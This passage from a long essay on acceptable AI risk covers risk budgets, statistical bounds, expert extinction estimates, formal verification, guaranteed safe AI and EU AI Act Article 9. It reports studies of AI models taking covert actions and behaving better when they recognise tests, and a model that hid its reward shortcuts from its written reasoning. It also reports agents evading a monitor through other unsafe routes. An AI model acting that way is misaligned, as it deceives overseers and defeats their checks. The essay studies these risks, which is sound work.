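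It is also unclear whether past risks should count against the budget. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the danger from those releases is largely over, and a consequentialist would say that only future risks matter. But if developers get a full budget again after every safe release, the budget never runs out and doesn't limit the total risk. Counting past risks makes more sense if governments set one budget in advance for the whole series of releases. Otherwise, it can seem to assume that surviving past risks makes the next release more dangerous. A government that sets such a budget and abandons it halfway because it has been lucky so far is running more risk than it had decided to accept.

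Under a risk budget, as under maxipok, a release that prevented more risk than it created might deserve a credit. Supporters of zero targets would object to having a budget at all, since a developer that has not used its allowance may feel entitled to use it. The most basic problem is that a budget only works if someone can measure how much risk each release adds.

### What a clean record shows

A developer might say that none of the many models it has released has caused a catastrophe. Statisticians can calculate how high the risk could still be. If the risk per release is *p*, the chance of *n* safe releases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the risk were any higher, the chance of such a record would be below 5%, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the risk per release.

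After 200 safe releases, the upper bound on the risk per release is 1.5%, which is 150 times the risk of 1 in 10,000. The developer would need 30,000 safe releases, or 7,500 years at its present rate, to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. It would need 75,000 years to confirm that the safeguard had reduced the risk to 1 in 100,000.

The true risk could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate. Someone who initially thought every possible value of *p* equally likely would put the risk of the next release at 1 in 202. But that starting point is hardly neutral, because it means initially expecting an even chance of catastrophe, which would be absurd for most new products.

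The calculation also assumes that all the releases are alike. But developers keep making their models more capable, so 200 safe releases of weak models show little about a model that can do things none of them could. It also takes time to learn whether a release was safe. Häggström points out that users often discover new abilities in a model many months after its release.

Estimating the risk of extinction from history raises a further problem, because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived. Some philosophers conclude that our survival so far is no evidence that the risk has been low. An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests otherwise. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but surely has good reason to think they missed on purpose. Regulators can partly avoid this dispute by studying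 near misses, which leave survivors to record them.

Engineers cannot prove very low risks by trial alone. To confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour, they would need three billion flight hours without a failure, so they test parts of the system separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires three barriers to fail, and 300 tests of each barrier without a failure show that each fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives a risk below one in a million, but only if the barriers fail independently. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that defeats all three, such as an attacker with the right password, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000. The separate tests don't rule out such an event, so engineers also have to rely on an argument, which could be wrong, that no single event would defeat all three barriers.

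### When the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe is really giving the chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. There may be a mistake in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

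P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the developer calculates that its safeguarded model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the argument behind this estimate has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, bringing the total to about 1 in 9,100, slightly higher than the developer's original estimate of the risk without the safeguard.

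Calculating more precisely would not help, because even if the developer's argument gave a risk of one in a billion, the full risk would still be about 1 in 10,000. The developer would do better to have outsiders look for mistakes, or to find another argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1 in 10,000.

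The space shuttle shows how wrong estimates of a small risk can be. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time the program ended, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

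The physicists who worried about an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere had a better argument. They feared that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy the reactions would produce with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. Physicists had studied the problem since 1942, but the three did not finish the surviving report until 1946, a year after the first test.

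They were right, but eight years later American weapons scientists wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of the lithium in a hydrogen bomb, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and the fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. So the scientists' confidence before the test was not a reliable guide to whether they had overlooked something.

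Häggström sees a parallel with GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources but called for further research, and OpenAI released it anyway. The physicists had less excuse for uncertainty in one respect, since known laws governed the reaction they feared, while OpenAI had no comparable theory of what its model could do.

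### The collider estimates

Particle physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions would create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert all the matter they touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into strange matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably not have survived, or astronomers would see many more exploding stars.

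This is the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, applied to the huge number of trials that have occurred in nature. One group calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was less than 2 in 100 million and considered this reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed, because with 6 billion people alive, a risk of that size means 120 expected deaths, which no laboratory could accept for the sake of an experiment. The other group's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that to be consistent with official policy on radiation, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in a million billion a year, even if future generations were left out of the calculation.

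Kent's criticism is a convincing objection to calling those bounds reassuring, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. The figures were upper limits on the risk, based on astronomical evidence, and the second group relied mainly on theory to conclude that a catastrophe was impossible. The collider ran from 2000 until early 2026 without causing one.

Physicists later made much bolder statements about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that they never published a probability for a disaster involving black holes, but that Michelangelo Mangano spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No argument is reliable enough to support that figure. If there were a one in a billion chance that the safety argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is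 10²² times Mangano's figure. But even that would mean only about 8 billionths of an expected death. The chance of a flawed argument can make an estimate worthless without making the activity unsafe, because the risk also depends on how likely disaster is if the argument is wrong.

Physicists' best evidence that particle collisions are safe is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without catastrophe. AI developers have no comparable natural record for superintelligence.

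### Estimates for AI

People mostly rely on judgment to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no natural trials and no accepted theory. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 to judge how much harm each of 24 AI risks might cause by 2030. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own.

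If companies and governments took no new safety measures, the experts estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and a 21% chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, their average estimates for both dropped to 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

A harm counted as catastrophic in these figures if it killed more than a million people or if it cost more than $100 billion, as Hurricane Katrina did, so the figures do not measure the chance of extinction. The risks also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under several headings. The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. With the safety measures in place, that chance could be as low as 12% if the same events accounted for all the risks, or above 70% if the risks were independent.

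AI researchers have answered more direct questions about extinction in surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2%, because some gave very high answers. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that differently worded questions got similar answers, although one version had a median of 10%. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least 10%.

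In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers the current risk low and worries about future systems. A 10% chance over ten years is roughly 1% a year, about 26 times the yearly risk that the developer in the running example poses without its safeguard. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects other personal estimates, including some cited below.

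| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030, without new safety measures | 21.5% |
| The same experts | The same harm, with practical safety measures | 12% |
| Participants in forecasting tournaments | A much larger catastrophe by 2030, with about 800 million deaths | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date given | 5% median, 16.2% mean |
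| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Extinction or a similar catastrophe | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | 10% to 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | 99.99% |

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions, but much of it is real disagreement. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

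Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times that of the researchers in 2023. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for studies of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting. Specialists in a particular risk often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do. But skilled forecasters have shown their accuracy mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

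Agreement between estimates can be weaker evidence than it seems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the survey question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their answers centred on about 10%, probably because their training data included estimates published by people. Human experts read the same estimates, so a hundred experts who say 10% provide less evidence than a hundred independent estimates would.

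Figures like these are too imprecise to reliably distinguish 5% from 20%, so a developer cannot use them to show that a particular release has a risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. But they make it difficult to treat the danger as negligible. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Hubinger's fears are groundless, but thinks the risk is 10% if they are not. By Ord's formula, the risk is still 1 in 1,000, which means 8 million expected deaths.

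Regulators may also be able to act without knowing which estimate is correct, if their rule would forbid the risk on every credible one. The lowest figure in the table, 0.01% (1 in 10,000), covers several years and excludes catastrophes with fewer deaths, but it is still about the same as the risk from one of the developer's unsafeguarded releases. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risks often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA's engineers also had no large set of trials to draw on before the *Challenger* disaster.

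### Whether tiny probabilities can be ignored

A dishonest person might exploit people who must give some weight to claims they think are almost certainly false. Bostrom illustrated this with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but whatever tiny probability he gives to the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. In the same way, someone could try to stop any new product by claiming that it might destroy a large enough number of future lives.

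*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the technology as a whole, but less clearly true of a single release, software update or engineer's decision.

Häggström thinks some risks are small enough to ignore. He would not object to a manoeuvre in traffic with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing his family. Even crossing a street probably has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, since a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He is less sure about a one in a million chance of extinction, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes those expected deaths very seriously, but will not call the risk forbidden based on that calculation alone.

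Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths causes little trouble if only people now alive count. At most 8 billion people can die, so a 10⁻³⁰ risk amounts to far less than a billionth of an expected death, and anyone can ignore it without a special rule. The possible loss is far larger if future people count too. Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population include people living in other galaxies and minds running on computers. With those estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk of extinction means trillions of expected deaths, which, taken literally, would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street.

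A cut-off would solve this problem by treating every probability below some level as zero. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, his estimate of a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. Since healthy men of that age do not worry about dying before tomorrow, he thought nobody should worry about anything less likely. The mathematician Émile Borel later suggested one in a million for matters that concern one person, but 10⁻¹⁵ for matters that concern the whole world. A cut-off is also practical, because nobody has time to consider every remote possibility and estimates of such small probabilities are mostly guesswork. When someone describes a far-fetched way that a release could end the world, it is usually possible to imagine an equally far-fetched way that the release could save it.

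How much risk a developer could ignore depends heavily on the cut-off. Buffon's would let it ignore any risk below 1 in 10,000, even one that amounts to nearly 800,000 expected deaths, while Borel's cut-off for the whole world would let it ignore almost none of the AI risks that anyone has estimated.

If a rule ignored risks below one in a million, a developer could get under the cut-off by dividing up the risk. It could split a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe into 1,000 small updates, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, and ignore the risk from each one. Parfit used nuclear reactors to show how such small risks add up. Suppose engineers ignored any one-in-a-million chance that a component would fail on a given day and cause a catastrophe. With many reactors and many such components, they would soon have run that risk a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe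 would be about 63%.

A strict cut-off can leave developers with no reason to take sensible precautions. If a developer could remove a one in 10 million chance of extinction by pressing a button, doing so would prevent 800 expected deaths with no downside, but the rule would disregard that benefit. HSE avoids this problem because it still requires reasonably practicable precautions against risks below its one-in-a-million line.

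The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that there is a more basic difficulty than choosing a level. In their example, a person who is certain to live one more year can exchange that year for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the possible lifespan by ten and reduces the probability by only a thousandth of itself, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has given up a guaranteed year of life for about a 1 in 5,000 billion billion chance of an unimaginably long life.

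A person who accepts every exchange will behave like Pascal with the mugger, and one who refuses at some point must say that a tiny loss of probability matters more than any increase in the reward. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better, a denial most philosophers find very hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas do not claim that any of these answers is comfortable.

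A cut-off works better if people apply it to the total risk from a series of actions instead of to each action, because a developer then could not get below it by splitting a release into updates. But someone still has to decide which releases to count. If each developer counts only its own, a thousand developers can each stay below the cut-off and together create a large risk. If they count everyone's, the total for AI is probably far above any cut-off that philosophers have proposed, and no developer may ignore its share just because it is small.

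## Whether the hazards of AI can be eliminated

If a developer may not ignore its share of the risk, perhaps it must eliminate that share. The usual objection is that this is impossible, and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can".

The principle that ought implies can protects developers less than it seems to. Someone whose eyesight is too poor to drive safely has no duty to drive safely but must not drive. Likewise, a developer that can't make its model safe can still decline to release it. The principle would excuse the developer only if the developer also had a duty to release the model, perhaps because people would die without it. The two duties would then conflict, and one would have to override the other.

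People also can't always excuse themselves by pointing to an inability they caused. A drunk driver who could not brake in time is still to blame for the crash, and a developer that chose a design nobody knows how to check is in a similar position.

A duty to eliminate harm can bind AI developers, but how much it would burden them depends on whether engineers can prove that useful models are safe. Developers could fulfil the duty fairly easily with such proofs, but without them it amounts to a ban on useful models.

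### What passing a test shows

Although a single failure proves that a system is unsafe, passing any number of tests cannot prove that it is safe, because the next input may cause a failure. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

According to *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026), a program is unsafe if at least one input makes it do something forbidden. Logicians call the claim that such an input exists a Σ₁ (sigma-one) claim, and one example proves it. The program is safe if no input makes it do anything forbidden. This is a Π₁ (pi-one) claim, and passed tests prove it only if the tester knows that they cover every case.

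A better AI tester will find more flaws in the same time, but a program in which it finds none may still have some. Suppose an AI searches a program for flaws and follows a rule for when to stop and call the program safe. Kang and Kim use a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 to show that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such procedure will pass infinitely many unsafe programs. If it passed only a finite number, someone could list them in a table and check the table before running the procedure. The table and the procedure together would then sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe, which Turing's theorem rules out.

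Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a tester could check every state a machine can reach. But a memory of only 300 bits has more than 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

By the 3/*n* rule, tests can still show that failures are rare if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet. This is hard to ensure because attackers look for situations that nobody tested. Developers therefore need an argument that connects their test results to their conclusion. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework in which the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, without such an argument.

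### Where the risk goes after a proof

Turing's theorem means that no single method can judge every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. They usually do this with an invariant, a property that is true at the start, that no step of the program can make false, and that rules out the harm. For example, the software for two traffic lights at a crossing might start with both lights red and turn one green only while the other is red. At least one light is then always red, so the two can never be green together. Programmers have proved much more complicated properties of real software, including seL4, the core of an operating system.

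Even a proof doesn't remove all the risk. According to Kang and Kim, the risk moves to four other places.

The program that checks the proof may have a bug. Mathematicians and engineers often use a proof checker called Lean. In 2026, its developers fixed a flaw in its core that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later version fixed three more flaws. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of them to prove a false statement.

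The mathematical theory behind the proof may contain a contradiction, in which case it can prove anything. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is probably an engineer's smallest concern, because every proof in the theory assumes that the theory is consistent, and mathematicians have studied that assumption for a century.

The formal definition of safety may not match what people meant by it. Engineers might prove that an AI can never send data out of a building over the network, but the AI could still persuade an employee to carry the data out.

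Finally, the mathematical description of the system may not match the real machine. A proof might assume that data can leave a computer only through a cable when the computer also has a wireless chip. Engineers have to check for such mismatches in every system they deploy, and attackers will look for them too.

The last two problems are the most serious for AI. A computer can check a very long proof, but people have to judge whether the definition of harm and the description of the world are right. A proof still helps a great deal, because outsiders can examine a few assumptions instead of everything the program might do.

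### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed building AI systems around such proofs, an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification, given the world model. Nobody would have to trust the AI itself, because a "gatekeeper" could block anything without a valid proof.

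The guarantee need not be absolute. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a programme on this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of a specification that caps the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. The approach could therefore succeed completely and still leave some risk, as practical elimination does in nuclear safety.

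The approach relies on proofs often being much easier to check than to find. For a power grid, engineers might look for a quantity, a little like energy, that always falls after a disturbance until the grid is stable again. Finding one can be very hard, but anyone who has one can show that the grid is stable without simulating every possible disturbance. An AI could search for the proof, and a small, trusted program could check it.

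AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts of AI-written mathematical proofs, many of them in a form that Lean can check. But a mathematician usually starts with a precise statement to prove, and nobody has stated precisely what it means for a general-purpose AI to do no harm.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They found no system that formally guarantees safety for a whole task. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. A proof based on a wrong translation could be valid without proving anything about what the user wanted.

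Blocking dangerous actions one at a time also had disappointing results. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak. They did their search in May 2026, so newer models may already do better.

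When ARIA began its programme in 2024, it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools, and now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Verified software would make many attacks harder, but that is a more modest goal than guaranteeing the safety of the AI itself.

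Other researchers have given up on covering every case. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, think that it is impractical to prove that a self-driving car or household robot is safe in every situation. They would instead prove that its failure rate is below a threshold θ (theta):

E[*f*(*x*)] < θ

Here *x* is a situation the machine might meet, *f*(*x*) is 1 if the machine fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all situations, weighted by how likely they are. Engineers could then lower the threshold as the technology improved. This approach is sensible for cars, because engineers can learn from ordinary driving which situations are common. Applying it to an AI catastrophe would be much harder, because nobody knows how often the situations that could lead to one will arise.

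### What training achieves

Developers of the most capable models mostly rely on training them to behave well and then measuring how often they misbehave. In a 2025 study of scheming, for example, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a model called o3 in more than 180 settings that differed from its safety training. The training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

That is more than a thirtyfold improvement, but 0.4% is still 1 in 250. If agents met a million such situations in a year, they would take about 4,000 covert actions. The study used settings designed to bring out bad behaviour, so the rate in normal use should be lower, and most covert actions would do little harm. But the study gives no reason to think more training of the same kind would bring the rate to zero.

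It is also unclear how much of the improvement was real, because some of it may have come from models getting better at spotting tests. The models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that they behaved better when they did.

In a small training run at Google, a model wrote less about taking shortcuts but took more of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says the company had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the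 start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those signs are a fair measure, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

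One small run can't show how often this happens, but it does show that developers should be careful about training a model against the same signs they use to detect bad behaviour.

### Acceptable misalignment

In an October 2026 paper on robots that keep learning after release, Van Lier and colleagues say they think no amount of training or design will make AI systems share human values completely. One approach would be to build a robot that can reason morally for itself. They doubt that engineers can do this, since it might require something like artificial consciousness, and a robot that made its own moral choices might not choose as people would.

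The alternative is to teach the robot a set of values, which raises four problems. Someone needs the authority to choose them. A short list leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one is likely to contain conflicts. People's values change over time. And engineers have to put the values, including their exceptions, into a form that the robot can follow.

This is a good argument that some misalignment will always remain, but a weaker argument that the risk of catastrophe will too. People disagree about privacy and politeness, but almost everyone agrees that a robot should not kill everybody. A robot could be wrong about many disputed questions and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Of the four problems, only the technical one makes it much harder to prevent extinction.

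Van Lier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop aiming for maximum alignment and ask when misalignment is acceptable. They set three conditions.

The remaining risk must have credible limits. Its probability matters, as do the number of people exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. A frequent failure may be acceptable if it is easy to repair.

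The developer must also be able to justify the risk publicly. Whether the risk is justifiable depends partly on who bears it and who had the power to accept it. A product's popularity doesn't justify its risks, because the people affected may lack information or alternatives.

Last, people must be able to change their minds about whether the risk is acceptable. Climate change, for example, has made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, so equipment that was once safe may not be safe now. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots gradually, in public places before homes, and stop if the risks could no longer be limited.

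They compare this to living with animals. People don't expect a dog to share human values, but they know roughly what dogs can and cannot do, and arrange their homes accordingly. The comparison suits household robots but not a superintelligence, because nobody knows what such a system would be unable to do. Gradual introduction also fails if the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

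The paper partly allows for this, since it denies that a low probability excuses a catastrophe and accepts that some systems should not be deployed. If no developer can fully prevent misalignment, and even a small chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, then developers should not deploy a system able to kill everyone unless it has reliable barriers that do not depend on its values.

### Whether partial safety can backfire

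In *AI Safety* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that imperfect safety measures can be worse than none. They compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, a safeguard might delay the first AI disaster until AI is powerful enough to make it much worse.

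The argument has four premises:

1. A failure will certainly happen. The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safeguards make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

A calculation shows when safeguards could backfire. Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and the death toll of a failure doubles every year. After ten years, researchers find a way to make AI safe. The table gives the expected deaths over the ten years.

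| Yearly chance of failure | If the first failure ends AI development | If development continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.1 million |
| 10% | 445,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 94,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the first failure ends AI development, a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10% raises expected deaths almost ninefold. To be better than having no safeguard, it would have to cut that chance to less than about 1 in 200. But if developers carry on after a failure, any reduction in the chance of failure lowers expected deaths.

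Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and a bystander can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be a bigger one, but the bystander should obviously still save it. They reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one. The second point is possible, but it is a guess about politics and a weak reason to leave people unprotected. They also argue that if safeguards are a mistake in one climb, they are a mistake in every later one. This assumes that each climb starts from the ground, whereas AI developers would still have their models and computer chips after a disaster.

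The first premise is also doubtful. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader asked whether the premise just assumed the conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues do give reasons for it. Safety depends on programmers, regulators and others who make mistakes. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while causing harm does not. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse could be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if AI keeps getting more powerful indefinitely. They don't show that a failure is certain before researchers make AI safe or governments stop its development. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, for example, the chance of getting through ten years without a failure would be 99%.

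The second premise is often true, but some safeguards limit the damage, as a net does when a climber falls. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures depend on the same fallible people and cannot bring back the dead. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they would make a fall less likely and less severe. They also concede that if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, their argument stops applying at heights where a fall might be fatal. If extinction is the worst that AI can do, the argument doesn't count against safeguards on systems that could already cause extinction.

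The third premise is true only of safeguards that help developers build more powerful systems. The paper itself exempts measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because they don't make the instruments more dangerous later. Another reader on LessWrong complained that the paper overlooks a halt to development, the safety measure many campaigners most want. A halt would keep developers from building more powerful systems.

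Consequentialists will accept the fourth premise, but people who believe in a right against risk may not. If a developer leaves out a safeguard so that an early disaster will warn everyone else, the developer sacrifices the victims for other people's benefit. Cappelen and colleagues call rejecting this premise to escape the argument "a bit desperate", but it is less so for someone who already thinks that people may not be sacrificed in this way.

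The argument therefore gives little reason to abandon safeguards. But before taking credit for a safeguard, a developer should consider whether it would have built a less powerful model without that safeguard.

### Building less, or not building

Developers can also remove some hazards by building less capable systems. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference, says that AI is hardest to control when it combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at its task but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but can only mow lawns. Even a self-driving car that drove better than any human would be very unlikely to escape human control, because it could only drive.

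A developer might come close to eliminating the danger that its system will take over by making the system without one of three properties, which are generality, autonomy and intelligence. This would not eliminate misuse, since a narrow biology model might still help someone make a weapon. The developer would also have to leave the property out from the start, because attackers may be able to remove protections added later. Song and colleagues report that when developers publish a model's weights, attackers can often undo the best available protections with only dozens of steps of further training. The main drawback of leaving a property out is that many customers want systems with all three.

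Nobody has yet shown how to eliminate the danger from systems that combine all three properties. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods could not provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems would behave, and neither ARIA's programme nor the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed had changed this by mid-2026. For now, the only way a developer can be sure that such a system will not cause a catastrophe is not to build it, and eliminating the danger worldwide would require a ban covering every developer.

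## What laws and company policies require of AI developers

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States allow highly capable general-purpose systems but require developers to manage the risks. These laws mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI used in sensitive areas and for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 9 covers the sensitive uses, which the Act calls "high-risk". According to the National Law Review, these include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

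The European Commission's *Article 9* combines elimination with acceptable risk. A company must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it must add suitable controls and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. This is the same order of priority as in the ISO/IEC guide. *Article 9* then requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

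Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable or what makes it so. Companies check their own compliance for most stand-alone systems, so they will usually make the first judgment. They will probably rely on technical standards, but Ziosi and colleagues note that most existing AI risk standards were written for narrow systems.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce or eliminate through a system's design or by providing technical information. This limit makes sense for problems outside the company's control, such as an employer that ignores the instructions. Taken literally, though, it also excludes any danger that nobody knows how to reduce, which may be the most serious kind. A court might well read this limit more narrowly.

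No company has to comply with Article 9 yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect six days earlier. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, would have required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) that this was unworkable because a company can nearly always do a little more to reduce risk.

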